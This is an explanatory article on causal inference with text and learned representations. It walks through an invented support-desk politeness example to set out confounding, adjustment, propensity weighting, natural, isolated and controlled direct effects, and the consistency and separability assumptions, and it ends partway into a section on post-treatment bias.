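# Estimating the causal effects of features in learned representations, and the assumptions the estimates require

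## Background: causal effects, confounding and learned representations

A text, an image or the internal state of an AI model has many features. An email to a support desk, for example, has a topic, a length, a tone and a level of detail, and any of these may affect how soon somebody answers it. Estimating the causal effect of one feature, called the treatment feature, means working out how much it changes an outcome, rather than how well it predicts that outcome. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) lists some typical questions: how positive reviews affect sales, whether polite complaints get faster responses, and how the description of a candidate changes voters' opinions. People who build AI systems ask similar questions, such as whether length alone raises an answer's score from a reward model, which grades the answers of other models.

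Statisticians developed the basic tools of causal inference for medicine, economics and the social sciences, where the treatment is usually something like a drug or a training programme and has its own column in a table. The tone of a text has no such column, so researchers who study it rely on learned representations, the vectors of numbers that trained models compute from texts and images. Most of the difficulties peculiar to this subject come from using those vectors in methods designed for a few well-understood variables.

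### Potential outcomes

Suppose an email is either polite ($T=1$) or curt ($T=0$), and somebody either answers it within a day ($Y=1$) or doesn't ($Y=0$). The email has two potential outcomes, where $Y(1)$ is the value $Y$ would take if the email were polite and $Y(0)$ is the value it would take if the email were curt. The effect of politeness on this email is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, which nobody can observe because the sender sent only one version.

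Sending the other version afterwards does not solve the problem. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, illustrates this with aspirin. If someone had a headache yesterday without taking the pill and has none today after taking it, we still have not observed both potential outcomes for the same unit, because yesterday's person and today's are different units. The headache might also have gone away anyway. Likewise, a support agent who has read the curt email is a different unit from the same agent before reading it.

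So researchers settle for an average over many units, the average treatment effect (ATE):

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

Whether comparing treated and untreated units recovers $\tau$ depends on how treatment was assigned. Ding simulates 500 patients whom a treatment harms on average, by about half a point. A perfect doctor, who knows every patient's individual effect, treats only those it will not harm, and the treated patients end up 2.17 points better off than the untreated. A clueless doctor flips a coin for each patient and finds a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect. The coin flip works because it makes treatment independent of the potential outcomes, so the two groups would have fared alike, on average, under the same treatment.

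Email writers usually choose their own tone, so it is not randomly assigned. An experiment may be infeasible when bad outcomes are costly or slow to arrive, as Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, observe of the effect of politeness on response time. Researchers must then use observational data, a record of what people happened to write and what happened next.

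### An invented example

Suppose a company has a record of 1,000 emails to its support desk. The numbers are invented.

| Topic | Polite emails | Answered within a day | Curt emails | Answered within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Technical | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 360 (72%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

Polite emails do better by 0.72 − 0.38 = 0.34 overall, but by only 0.10 within each topic. The rest of the gap arises because people with billing questions mostly write politely and billing questions are easier to answer. Topic is a confounder because it affects the outcome and either causes the treatment feature or shares a cause with it.

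If topic is the only confounder, we can calculate how much it distorts the comparison. Had the 500 polite emails been curt, the desk would have answered 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62 of them. It answered 0.38 of the emails that were curt. The two groups would therefore have differed by 0.24 even if politeness had no effect. Adding the 0.10 effect of politeness gives the raw difference of 0.34.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In a set of kidney-stone cases that Ding reproduces, open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a small puncture in 83%. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons had used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

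### Diagrams, interventions and the adjustment formula

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The email example needs three arrows: topic → tone, topic → reply and tone → reply. Tone and reply are associated partly through the arrow tone → reply, which is the effect of interest, and partly through the path from tone back to topic and then forward to reply.

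Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use such diagrams to distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. Observing that an email is polite restricts attention to the polite emails, most of which concern billing. They represent making an email polite by deleting every arrow that points into tone and leaving the others in place, and they write this intervention with the do operator. In the example, $P(Y=1 \mid T=1)$ is 0.72, the share of polite emails that got an answer. $P(Y=1 \mid do(T=1))$ is the share that would get an answer if every email were polite, which the table does not show directly.

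It can still be calculated, because the surgery leaves two things as they were. The mix of topics stays the same, since tone does not cause topic, and so does the chance of a reply for each combination of topic and tone. Writing $Z$ for topic, this gives the adjustment formula:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid T=t, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Half of the emails concern billing. If all the emails were polite, the desk would answer 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60 of them, and if all were curt, it would answer 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50, a difference of 0.10. The raw comparison uses the same four reply rates but weights them differently, because billing emails make up 80% of the polite group and 20% of the curt group.

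A second route to the same number goes through the propensity score, the probability that the treatment feature is present given the variables adjusted for: $e(z)=P(T=1 \mid Z=z)$. Here it is 0.8 for billing emails and 0.2 for technical ones. Inverse propensity weighting counts each polite email $1/e(z)$ times and each curt email $1/(1-e(z))$ times:

$$\tau = E\left[\frac{T\,Y}{e(Z)} - \frac{(1-T)\,Y}{1-e(Z)}\right].$$

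With a weight of 1.25 each, the 400 polite billing emails represent all 500 billing emails. With a weight of 5 each, the 100 polite technical emails represent all 500 technical emails. The weighted reply count for polite emails is 320/0.8 + 40/0.2 = 600 out of 1,000. For curt emails, it is 70/0.2 + 120/0.8 = 500 out of 1,000. The difference in weighted reply rates is again 0.10.

The two calculations must agree algebraically because they use the same cells of the same table, so their agreement is not an independent check on the answer. They can give different answers when there are too many variables for a table and an analyst has to fit models instead. The adjustment formula then depends on a good model of the outcome, weighting depends on a good model of the treatment, and doubly robust estimators combine the two. Weighting also makes it easy to see the problem with a propensity of 0 or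 1, which puts a zero in a denominator.

The backdoor criterion, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell state it, sets two conditions on the variables to adjust for. They must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, and they must not include anything the treatment affects. Suppose politeness works by putting the support agent in a good mood. Mood is then associated with both tone and reply, just as topic is, but adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study. We cannot tell from these associations alone that we should adjust for topic but not mood. Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that a confounder cannot be defined in terms of associations, and that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test.

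The 0.10 is the effect of politeness only if four conditions hold. Consistency means that the recorded outcome for a polite email is its $Y(1)$, with no hidden versions of politeness that have different effects. Separability means that an email's tone could change while its other features stayed fixed. No unmeasured confounding means that, among emails on the same topic, tone is independent of the potential outcomes. Overlap means that both polite and curt emails are possible on every topic. These conditions allow identification, which means expressing a causal quantity as something computable from the distribution of observed data.

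Potential outcomes and the do operator are two notations for much the same thing. Pearl notes that $P(Y=y \mid do(T=t))$ is the probability that the potential outcome $Y(t)$ equals $y$. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, regards the potential outcome framework and causal diagrams as complementary. Diagrams express assumptions in a form close to how researchers think about causes, and they help most when there are many variables. Potential outcomes are more closely tied to study design and estimation, and Imbens criticizes the literature on diagrams for relying too much on toy models. Researchers who study text use both frameworks.

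### Features of a whole object

The table of emails has one column for tone and another for topic. Real emails are harder to analyze because the company has only their text, with no separate record of either.

In a drug trial, a doctor can change whether a patient takes the pill without changing the patient's record. The politeness of an email is harder to change separately because it is a function of the whole email, $T=g(X)$, where $X$ is the complete text. For example, "Thanks a lot" is polite after a favour but can be sarcastic after the third outage in a week. Egami and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call such a $g$ a codebook function, after the written instructions that human coders follow. They give the example of a function that takes a candidate's biography and indicates whether the candidate is a lawyer. The text's other features, such as its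 topic and length, are functions of the same words, so changing the words to alter the tone can also change those features.

Randomly assigning texts to readers makes the readers of different texts comparable, but not the texts themselves. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an experiment in which 1,886 voters rated randomly assigned biographies, from a pool of 1,246, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The biographies that mention military service may also differ from the rest in education, family and length. Having a language model write the biographies to order does not solve this, because a model that has learned which attributes tend to occur together in real texts may change several of them when the prompt mentions only one.

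An analyst would thus like to adjust for everything else in the text without knowing in advance what it is. Grouping emails by their full text, as the table groups them by topic, would not work, because hardly any two emails are identical and nearly every group would have one member. Veitch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* that the text may contain all the information needed for the adjustment but has too many dimensions for any realistic amount of data. Adjustment needs only the parts that predict the treatment and the outcome, so a much shorter summary could be enough.

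When a neural network processes a text, each layer turns the input into a vector, often of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A vector from inside the network is called a hidden state or activation, and a vector meant to summarise a whole text is called an embedding. Training tends to place texts with similar content near one another, which makes the vectors useful for finding comparable texts. But the individual numbers rarely have a plain meaning, and none is labelled "topic", so a researcher can't simply hold that number fixed while tone varies. The same text can also have more than one representation. Imai and Nakamura point out that a language model's internal vectors differ between writing a text and repeating it word for word on request.

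A good representation also creates a problem that the table did not have. The text determines whether an email is polite, so the propensity score given the text is exactly 0 or 1, and the same is true given a vector that preserves everything in the text. Gui and Veitch focus on this apparent failure of overlap. An analyst needs a summary that keeps enough information to remove confounding but not enough to determine the treatment.

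### Responses in the world and outputs of a model

The outcomes in the examples so far are people's responses: a reply, a sale, a voter's rating. The other kind of outcome is a model's output, such as the label from a spam classifier, the score from a reward model, or the text a language model generates.

Ding's point about aspirin does not apply to the second kind. A classifier with fixed weights and no memory is the same unit on every run, so a researcher can feed it the polite version of an email, then the curt one, and observe both potential outcomes. The researcher still can't be sure that the edit changed only politeness. If the polite version is also longer, the difference between the two outputs is the combined effect of politeness and length.

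Some studies involve both kinds. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer a language model, altering its activations as it writes so that its comments contain more or less of a chosen feature. The comments are the model's output, and they can then be the treatment in an experiment on human readers. The same doubt applies there, because steering toward one feature will probably also change features that tend to occur with it.

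### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Models are very good at finding features that predict an outcome, but the best predictors are not necessarily causes. Suppose that in the invented example every billing email quotes an invoice number, no technical email does, and the support agents ignore it. The desk answered 390 of the 500 billing emails and 160 of the 500 technical ones, so the reply rate is 0.78 − 0.32 = 0.46 higher for emails with an invoice number. The invoice number predicts a reply better than politeness does, with its raw difference of 0.34, but adding one to a technical email would not make a reply more likely.

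Feldman and colleagues respect this distinction when they choose features to steer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sparse combination of many learned features, to find the features that best predict a label, such as whether a public comment at a Californian council meeting was civil. They treat these features as a source of causal hypotheses and leave the researcher to decide which to test experimentally.

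A feature that predicts an outcome weakly, or even negatively, can still be a cause of it. If we swapped the group sizes in the email table, so that 400 of the polite emails were technical and 400 of the curt ones concerned billing, but kept the reply rate for each combination of tone and topic, politeness would still raise the reply rate by ten percentage points within each topic. Overall, though, the desk would answer 48% of the polite emails and 62% of the curt ones.

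## What "the effect of a feature" can mean

The effect of politeness on replies can mean any of several numbers. These were hard to tell apart in the first table of emails because politeness added ten percentage points on both topics. Suppose instead that politeness helps a lot with billing questions and hardly at all with technical ones. The groups are the same size as before, and topic is still the only other feature that matters.

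| Topic | Polite emails | Answered within a day | Curt emails | Answered within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Technical | 100 | 35 (35%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 395 (79%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

Politeness now adds 0.20 on billing emails and 0.05 on technical ones. Its effect is 0.41, 0.17, 0.125 or 0.08, depending on which emails we compare and how we average them, and all four figures are calculated correctly.

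### One text against another

The most literal comparison would be between the exact wordings of two emails. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give two reasons not to estimate this kind of effect, using the example of an instructor who wants her course description to attract more students. Descriptions almost never recur word for word, so the university's records contain no group of courses from which to estimate the effect of any one description. The estimate would also be of little use to her, because nobody wants every course to have the same description. She wants to know which features to use when she writes her own.

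Companies do compare exact texts when they run A/B tests. They show each person one of two advertisements at random, and they can estimate the effect because thousands of people take part. But *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* points out that these tests compare blocks of text without trying to explain why one does better. If the winning advertisement is shorter and also mentions a discount, the copywriter still doesn't know which of those features to repeat.

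Researchers avoid both problems by comparing two populations of texts, one with the feature and one without. Many different wordings then count as polite, and no single wording has to recur. The researchers still have to decide how the texts' other properties are distributed in each population, and the definitions below differ mainly in that choice.

### The natural effect

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, leave everything else as it comes. Write $T$ for the treatment feature, $Z$ for the remaining features and $Y(t,z)$ for a reader's response to a text with those values. The natural effect is

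$$\tau_{\text{nat}} = E_{Z \mid T=1}[Y(1,Z)] - E_{Z \mid T=0}[Y(0,Z)],$$

where the averages also run over readers. For the emails it is 0.79 − 0.38 = 0.41. Polite emails keep their usual mix of topics, which is 80% billing, and curt emails keep theirs, which is 20% billing.

This is the causal effect of giving a reader a text from one population instead of the other, not the effect of politeness alone. In the experiment Neubrander and colleagues describe for measuring it, researchers collect documents with and without the feature, assign each reader one at random, and take the difference in mean outcomes. They do not need to adjust for the documents' other features, because those are part of what the experiment compares.

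Even for this purpose, a raw difference from existing records may be wrong. If polite emails tended to arrive on weekday mornings, when the desk is fully staffed, some of the 0.41 difference would come from staffing, which is not a feature of any email. The raw difference equals the natural effect only if nothing outside the emails contributes to it.

The natural effect also depends on the collection of texts. With the group sizes swapped, as in the earlier example, it would be 0.46 − 0.62 = −0.16. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a method that transfers an estimate from a randomized source corpus to a target corpus by weighting each response according to how much more probable its text is in the target than in the source. On three datasets where they knew the target's average response, weights from a trained classifier gave smaller errors than a baseline that predicted the target responses.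 Weights from a prompted language model did better than the baseline on two datasets but much worse on the third, hate speech (a normalized error of 0.943 against 0.351). In their study of responses to hateful content on social media, the effects of linguistic attributes changed significantly from one corpus to another.

### The isolated effect

In a second paper, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, the same researchers give both populations the same distribution of remaining features, which they call $P^*$:

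$$\tau_{\text{iso}} = E_{Z \sim P^*}[Y(1,Z) - Y(0,Z)].$$

The definition leaves $P^*$ open. The paper recommends two choices as practical: the distribution in all the texts, which gives the isolated average treatment effect (IATE), and the distribution in the texts that have the feature, which gives the isolated average treatment effect on the treated (IATT). A third possibility is the distribution in the texts without the feature.

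| Emails that supply $P^*$ | Share about billing | Isolated effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|
| All (IATE) | 50% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 |
| Polite (IATT) | 80% | 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17 |
| Curt | 20% | 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 |

Which effect is relevant depends on the decision. The desk currently answers 585 of the 1,000 emails. It would answer 625 if every curt writer became polite, because half of the emails would gain 0.08 each, and 500 if every polite writer became curt, because the other half would lose 0.17 each. The IATE of 0.125 is the difference between these two hypothetical cases, per email, and neither case is the company's current situation. For a manager considering asking customers to be more polite, the relevant effect is 0.08, since only the curt writers would change.

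Every isolated effect here is a weighted average of 0.20 and 0.05, so no choice of $P^*$ could produce 0.41. The natural effect equals the IATT of 0.17 plus the same 0.24 of confounding by topic as in the first table.

The idea of choosing the weights is older. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* borrows the average marginal component effect from conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles made up of several attributes. To find the effect of military service in a candidate's biography, for example, an analyst chooses weights for different occupations and family backgrounds and averages over them. These weights serve the same purpose as $P^*$. But a conjoint experiment has a short list of attributes, whereas nobody can list all the remaining features of a free text.

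*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) proposes prompting a language model to make a text angrier while leaving all its other properties as they were. This comes close to the definition, but the paper warns that bias in the model's rewriting can affect whether the change isolates anger.

### Features that come in degrees

Politeness is often a matter of degree, and readers may disagree about it. Wibisono and Wang give each text $a$ a score $f(a)$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of raters who would say that it has the feature. They keep the score away from both ends so that either rating is always possible. Then they shift the distribution of texts towards the feature or away from it. Leaving background variables out of the notation, and holding the remaining features at $z$, the two distributions are

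$$p_{\text{on}}(a \mid z) = \frac{f(a)}{\pi(z)}\,p(a \mid z), \qquad p_{\text{off}}(a \mid z) = \frac{1-f(a)}{1-\pi(z)}\,p(a \mid z),$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the average score among texts with those remaining features.

For example, three equally common billing emails might have politeness scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and reply probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Shifting towards politeness gives them weights of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07 and an expected reply rate of 0.853. Shifting away reverses the weights and gives 0.747. The effect is about 0.11, smaller than the 0.20 difference between the most and least polite emails, because all three emails appear in both shifted populations. A different scoring rule would give a different number, so the definition of the effect includes the score.

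This comparison uses only texts that people actually wrote, and it doesn't require an estimate for any individual text. Wibisono and Wang use it to search for the feature with the largest effect, which they call the maximally influential feature, but it works just as well for a feature chosen in advance. It still requires choosing between natural and isolated effects. For example, if length is not among the features held fixed, the shift may change length along with politeness. Wibisono and Wang call such a shift a "bundled policy".

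### The controlled direct effect

An email's politeness and its other properties, treated as separate so far, can overlap. Gui and Veitch allow for this by splitting the text into three parts. One part depends only on the treatment feature, like the word "please". Another depends only on other properties, like an invoice number. The third depends on both. For example, a polite writer with a billing question might explain which charge looks wrong, where a curt one writes "fix this bill", so the explanation depends on both tone and topic.

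Call the three parts $X_T$, $X_Z$ and $X_{T \wedge Z}$. Politeness can affect the reply directly, through $X_T$, and also through $X_{T \wedge Z}$. Gui and Veitch's target, a version of the controlled direct effect (CDE), includes only the direct path:

$$\text{CDE} = E_{X_{T \wedge Z},\,X_Z \mid T=1}\big[E[Y \mid X_{T \wedge Z}, X_Z, do(T=1)] - E[Y \mid X_{T \wedge Z}, X_Z, do(T=0)]\big].$$

The CDE is the average effect, across the polite emails, of changing only the purely polite wording and leaving everything that depends on their other properties as it is. If the emails contain nothing that depends on both tone and topic, the CDE equals the IATT of 0.17. If instead 0.05 of the 0.20 gain on billing emails comes from the fuller explanations, the direct gain on those emails is 0.15, and the CDE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13.

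The 0.13 is also an isolated effect over polite emails, with the explanation counted among the remaining features. Choosing between 0.13 and 0.17 requires deciding whether explaining the problem is part of being polite. Gui and Veitch don't claim their formalization is the only reasonable one. They chose it partly because they could show how to estimate it.

The choice of target can change the sign of an estimate in real data. Gui and Veitch analyzed consumer complaints to a financial regulator, with politeness as the treatment and a response within 15 days as the outcome. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely response (95% interval: 0.7 to 6.8 points less likely). After adjusting for the rest of the text, they estimated that politeness made a timely response 20 points more likely (17.1 to 22.9). Both figures could be right, since they describe different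 comparisons. But the second depends much more on the method, whose intervals were too narrow in simulations. Gui and Veitch note that the positive estimate matches intuition, but that is only weak evidence for it.

### What the writer intends and what the reader perceives

Even with everything else fixed, "polite" might describe what the writer meant or how the reader took it. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, write $T$ for the writer's intention and $\tilde{T}$ for the reader's perception, and define an effect for each:

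$$\psi^{\text{wri}} = E[Y \mid do(T=1)] - E[Y \mid do(T=0)], \qquad \psi^{\text{rea}} = E[Y \mid do(\tilde{T}=1)] - E[Y \mid do(\tilde{T}=0)].$$

Pryzant and colleagues mainly want to know the effect of the writer's intention, because it is easy to imagine intervening on it by telling people to write politely or not to. But intention is correlated with other things the writer meant to convey, which are not in the data. The reader's perceptions come entirely from the text, which the analyst has. Pryzant and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of perception instead, and prove that it equals the effect of intention if the text accounts for all confounding between perception and outcome, there is overlap, and readers always perceive what writers intend.

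To see what the last condition does, suppose the support agents perceive 90% of the emails meant politely and 10% of those meant curtly as polite, whatever the topic. If perceived politeness adds 0.125 on average, and intention matters only through perception, intending to be polite adds (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.125 = 0.10. A company that trains people to write needs the 0.10 figure, because agents will sometimes misread the emails, while a psychologist studying how agents react to politeness needs the 0.125.

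The condition is plausible for product reviews, where the writer's star rating makes the intention clear, but much less plausible for irony. Most datasets also record neither variable, and instead have a label from a classifier or a word list. Pryzant and colleagues show that, with the right adjustment for the text, errors in this label shrink the estimated effect without reversing its sign, as long as the classifier does better than chance and the effect has the same sign for all texts. The effect in the email data would have the same sign for all texts, but the effect of a feature that pleases some readers and annoys others might not.

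Pryzant and colleagues' model assumes that telling writers to be polite doesn't change their other choices, but real people might also write longer emails. An experiment that gave this instruction would measure the effect of politeness together with the effects of any changes that come with it. It still wouldn't measure the natural effect of 0.41, because telling writers to be polite doesn't change whether they are writing about a technical fault or a billing question.

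### Selecting texts and revising them

The natural effect suits people who choose among existing texts. If a forum shows fewer posts with profanity, its readers will also see fewer of the insults that tend to come with it. The forum's owners want to know how the whole change affects readers, including the part due to fewer insults.

Lin and colleagues (2023) give another argument for the natural effect. Optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it may be hard to say what the effect of optimism without positive emotion means. We can also learn little about that effect from a corpus with almost no texts that are optimistic but lack positive emotion. These are good reasons to report the natural effect of optimism, but the natural effect is still not the effect of optimism alone.

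People who revise texts usually need an isolated effect. Lin and colleagues consider machine-generated texts in which factual inaccuracies tend to accompany inflammatory language. The natural effect of inaccuracy on readers' beliefs would include some of the effect of the inflammatory language, so a developer couldn't tell from it whether to fix the facts, the tone or both. Even an average isolated effect is too coarse for a single writer, since a customer with a billing question should expect politeness to add 0.20 and one with a technical question should expect it to add 0.05.

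Isolation is just as necessary when the text only records something else. Lin and colleagues also studied Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. A patient choosing between the drugs wants to know the effect of the drug itself, apart from other differences between the people who post about each. The 95% intervals of all the isolated estimates contained the result of a clinical trial used as a benchmark, but they also contained zero, so the posts were not enough to determine which drug worked better.

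### Hard cases

Defining an isolated effect requires separating the feature from everything else, and for many features it is unclear how to do so. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, include in the treatment whatever must change when the feature changes, and count as confounders only features that could conceivably stay fixed. They apply this rule to an experiment on American support for the Hong Kong protesters. A writer can add or remove a sentence about past US commitments to Hong Kong without changing the surrounding text. But changing a passage's ideological orientation necessarily changes its rhetoric, framing and content, so these are part of the treatment.

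Humour that comes with warmth is a fairly easy case under this rule. Jokes can be cold or cruel, so warmth could stay fixed when humour changes, which makes it a remaining feature. Comic timing is not a remaining feature, because removing it also removes the joke. Choosing $P^*$ is harder. In a corpus of film scripts, the IATE averages over all the scenes, including funerals that would have to become funny with no change in warmth. The IATT covers only the scenes that are already funny and compares them with the same scenes without the humour, which is easier to picture.

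Software can change the gender signaled by the name on a job application without changing any other word, but a name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. These are remaining features because they could stay fixed while gender changes, so a researcher should use many pairs of names that match on them. Holding the reader's assumptions about women or men fixed, however, would remove part of the effect, because those assumptions result from the perceived gender.

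Changing the name on a job application shows whether an employer would treat the same application differently if it appeared to come from a woman. This is the isolated effect, and someone investigating discrimination by this employer needs to know it. The natural effect is the difference in how the employer treats the applications that women and men actually send, which may also differ in occupation or career breaks. Earlier discrimination may have caused some of those differences, and changing the name on a finished application cannot reveal that.

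## Whether a feature can change while everything else stays the same

Most features of a text are harder to change on their own than the name on a job application. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, point out that researchers can change a feature only by changing the text, which may alter something else. Estimating the feature's effect therefore requires assuming that its two values are well defined (consistency) and that it can change while the rest of the text stays the same (separability).

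### What consistency assumes

For whole texts, consistency requires that if customer $i$ sends the text $X_i$, the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for that text, $Y_i = Y_i(X_i)$. This notation assumes no interference, meaning that the reply to one customer doesn't depend on how other customers wrote.

A busy support desk could violate this. In the first table of emails, the desk answered 550 out of 1,000, and politeness added ten percentage points on each topic. Suppose the staff can manage only 550 replies and answer polite emails before curt ones. Any one customer would still gain by being polite, but the desk would answer 550 emails whether all the customers were polite or all were curt, so the average effect of making every email polite would be zero.

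Experiments can have interference too. Each voter in the candidate study rated up to four biographies, and reading about a war hero may lead a voter to rate the next candidate lower. When a language model writes the texts, Imai and Nakamura advise against using a model with memory or processing texts in batches, since batching can create unknown correlations between the texts.

Consistency also rules out hidden versions of the treatment. This condition is easy to meet when the treatment is a whole text. Wibisono and Wang represent texts as numerical vectors and require that no two different texts in the data share a vector, so that each vector has only one potential outcome. The condition is harder to meet when the treatment is a feature such as politeness, because many different texts count as polite. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* gives the example of two biographies that both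 mention military service, but one adds a dishonourable discharge.

Suppose that honourable service raises a candidate's rating by 6 points, that service ending in a dishonourable discharge lowers it by 20, and that 10% of the biographies with service include such a discharge. The average effect of service is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4 points. This is correct for the collection as a whole, but it is not the effect for either kind of candidate, and it would be different in a collection with another mix. An analyst also cannot simply hold the discharge fixed as a remaining feature, because nobody can be discharged without having served.

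Many experiments use only one text for each condition. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles in two political science journals that used text as a treatment, and found this in 97% of the 29 survey experiments among them. Their own experiment on support for the Hong Kong protesters used many texts. *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2025) reports that the experiment had about 15 variants of the passage for each of seven features, and that each text joined two or three passages at random. Mentioning past US commitments raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in the first wave (95% interval 1.8 to 8.6), averaged over many wordings.

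Finally, consistency requires the feature to be a fixed function of the object, the codebook function $T=g(X)$. A researcher can break this requirement without noticing. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* describes a hypothetical experiment on four people in which the outcome is what they write. With the treatment, the first two would write about a candidate's morals and the other two about polarization. Without it, the first two would write about taxes and the other two about immigration. If the first two people receive the treatment, the researcher reads only about morals and immigration and will probably create two categories. If the first and third receive it, all four topics appear and the codebook will probably have four categories. How one person's answer is coded then depends on who else received the treatment, even though the four people never met.

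The same thing happens to a treatment feature when a researcher revises the definition of politeness after seeing which emails got replies. To avoid this, the researcher develops the codebook on a random part of the data, half by default, and uses the rest only once, to estimate the effect. Splitting the data also guards against finding effects that exist only by chance in one sample.

A fixed codebook may still misclassify texts. Imai and Nakamura code a biography as having a military background if it contains "military", "veteran" or "army". A biography of a Navy pilot might contain none of these words, while one that calls its subject an army doctor's son contains "army" even if he never served. The estimate is the effect of whatever the rule picks out, so a researcher who reports it as the effect of military service also needs evidence that the rule correctly identifies people who served.

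### Separability in symbols and in words

Write $T = g_T(X)$ for the treatment feature and $Z = g_Z(X)$ for the remaining features that affect the outcome. Imai and Nakamura first assume that a text affects the outcome only through these two:

$$Y_i(x) = Y_i\big(g_T(x),\, g_Z(x)\big).$$

They then require that the treatment feature is not a function of the remaining features, so there is no $\tilde g_T$ with

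$$g_T(x) = \tilde g_T\big(g_Z(x)\big).$$

This must hold even for particular values of $Z$: no combination of remaining features may settle whether the treatment feature is present. Overlap follows from this part of the assumption. The remaining features must not be a function of the treatment feature either. That is, there must be no $g'$ and $\tilde g_Z$ with

$$g_Z(x) = \tilde g_Z\big(g_T(x),\, g'(x)\big) \text{ for all } x, \quad \tilde g_Z\big(1, g'(x')\big) \neq \tilde g_Z\big(0, g'(x')\big) \text{ for some } x'.$$

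In words, switching the treatment feature on or off must not change the remaining features.

Taken literally, this last condition could never hold if $Z$ has more than one value. For a counterexample, let $g'$ return the whole text, and let $\tilde g_Z$ give the correct $Z$ for the text's actual value of $T$ and an incorrect $Z$ for the other value. The condition makes sense only if $g'(x)$ represents the parts of the text that a change in $T$ would not affect. Identifying those parts requires a causal judgement about how people write and edit.

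Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Supplementary Materials*, illustrate the assumption with two small collections of sentences. In one, the treatment feature is a male pronoun and the remaining feature is whether the sentence mentions a lawyer or doctor. The two features are associated, since two thirds of the sentences about lawyers and doctors have a male pronoun, compared with one third of the others. But "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession, so the features are separable. Association between features is ordinary confounding, which an analyst can adjust for.

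In the other collection, the treatment feature is the title "Mr." and the remaining feature is a male pronoun. Changing the subject of "Mrs. Park loves her children" to Mr. Park also changes "her" to "his", so separability fails. Some of the pronouns in the four sentences refer to other people, and some sentences have no pronoun, so every combination of title and pronoun still appears. A check for overlap would therefore not detect the failure.

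### Military service and clarity

A candidate's military service can be removed from some biographies without changing anything else, but not from others. One biography in the candidate study describes Anthony Higgins, who went to Yale, became a lawyer in Delaware and served in the army in 1864. Deleting the sentence about the army leaves his education and legal career unchanged. For a career officer, though, military service is the occupation. If occupation is among the remaining features, "army officer" implies that the candidate served, which violates the first requirement. Removing the service means either leaving the candidate without an occupation or inventing one, and the estimate will depend on whether the invented occupation is, for example, teacher or banker.

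An analyst could consider only candidates with a civilian career and estimate the effect of adding a period of military service. Alternatively, the analyst could estimate the effect of replacing a specified mix of civilian careers with a military one. Both are reasonable, but a campaign deciding whether to mention a lawyer's two years in the army needs the first estimate.

Clarity is harder because it is made of other features: short sentences, familiar words, defined terms and a sensible order. If the remaining features include all of these, clarity cannot change while they stay fixed. If they include none of these, a change in clarity comes with changes in several of them. Nakamura and Imai's rule, which puts into the treatment whatever must change with the feature, does not determine which components to include. Any single component could stay fixed, but not all of them at once. For example,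 a writer can make a text clearer by defining its terms and leaving its sentences long. It may be better to study one component, such as sentence length, or to define the treatment as a particular kind of rewriting.

Adjustment can make an estimate less accurate when two features share most of their typical words. Imai and Nakamura simulated outcomes for 4,000 generated biographies, with a true effect between 10 and 20. When the treatment feature was military background, their own estimator, which adjusts for a learned summary of the text, had an average error of −0.3 under weak confounding, and 94% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect. They then used two topics with largely the same typical words, such as "college", "political" and "senator", as the treatment feature and the main confounder. The estimator's average error rose to 3.2, compared with 2.2 for the unadjusted difference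 between the groups, and none of its intervals from 200 simulations contained the true effect.

### Post-treatment bias

The second requirement of separability is meant to prevent post-treatment bias, the error that comes from adjusting for something the treatment changes. Such an adjustment can remove part of the effect, as it did in the earlier example of the support agent's mood, or create the appearance of an effect where there is none.

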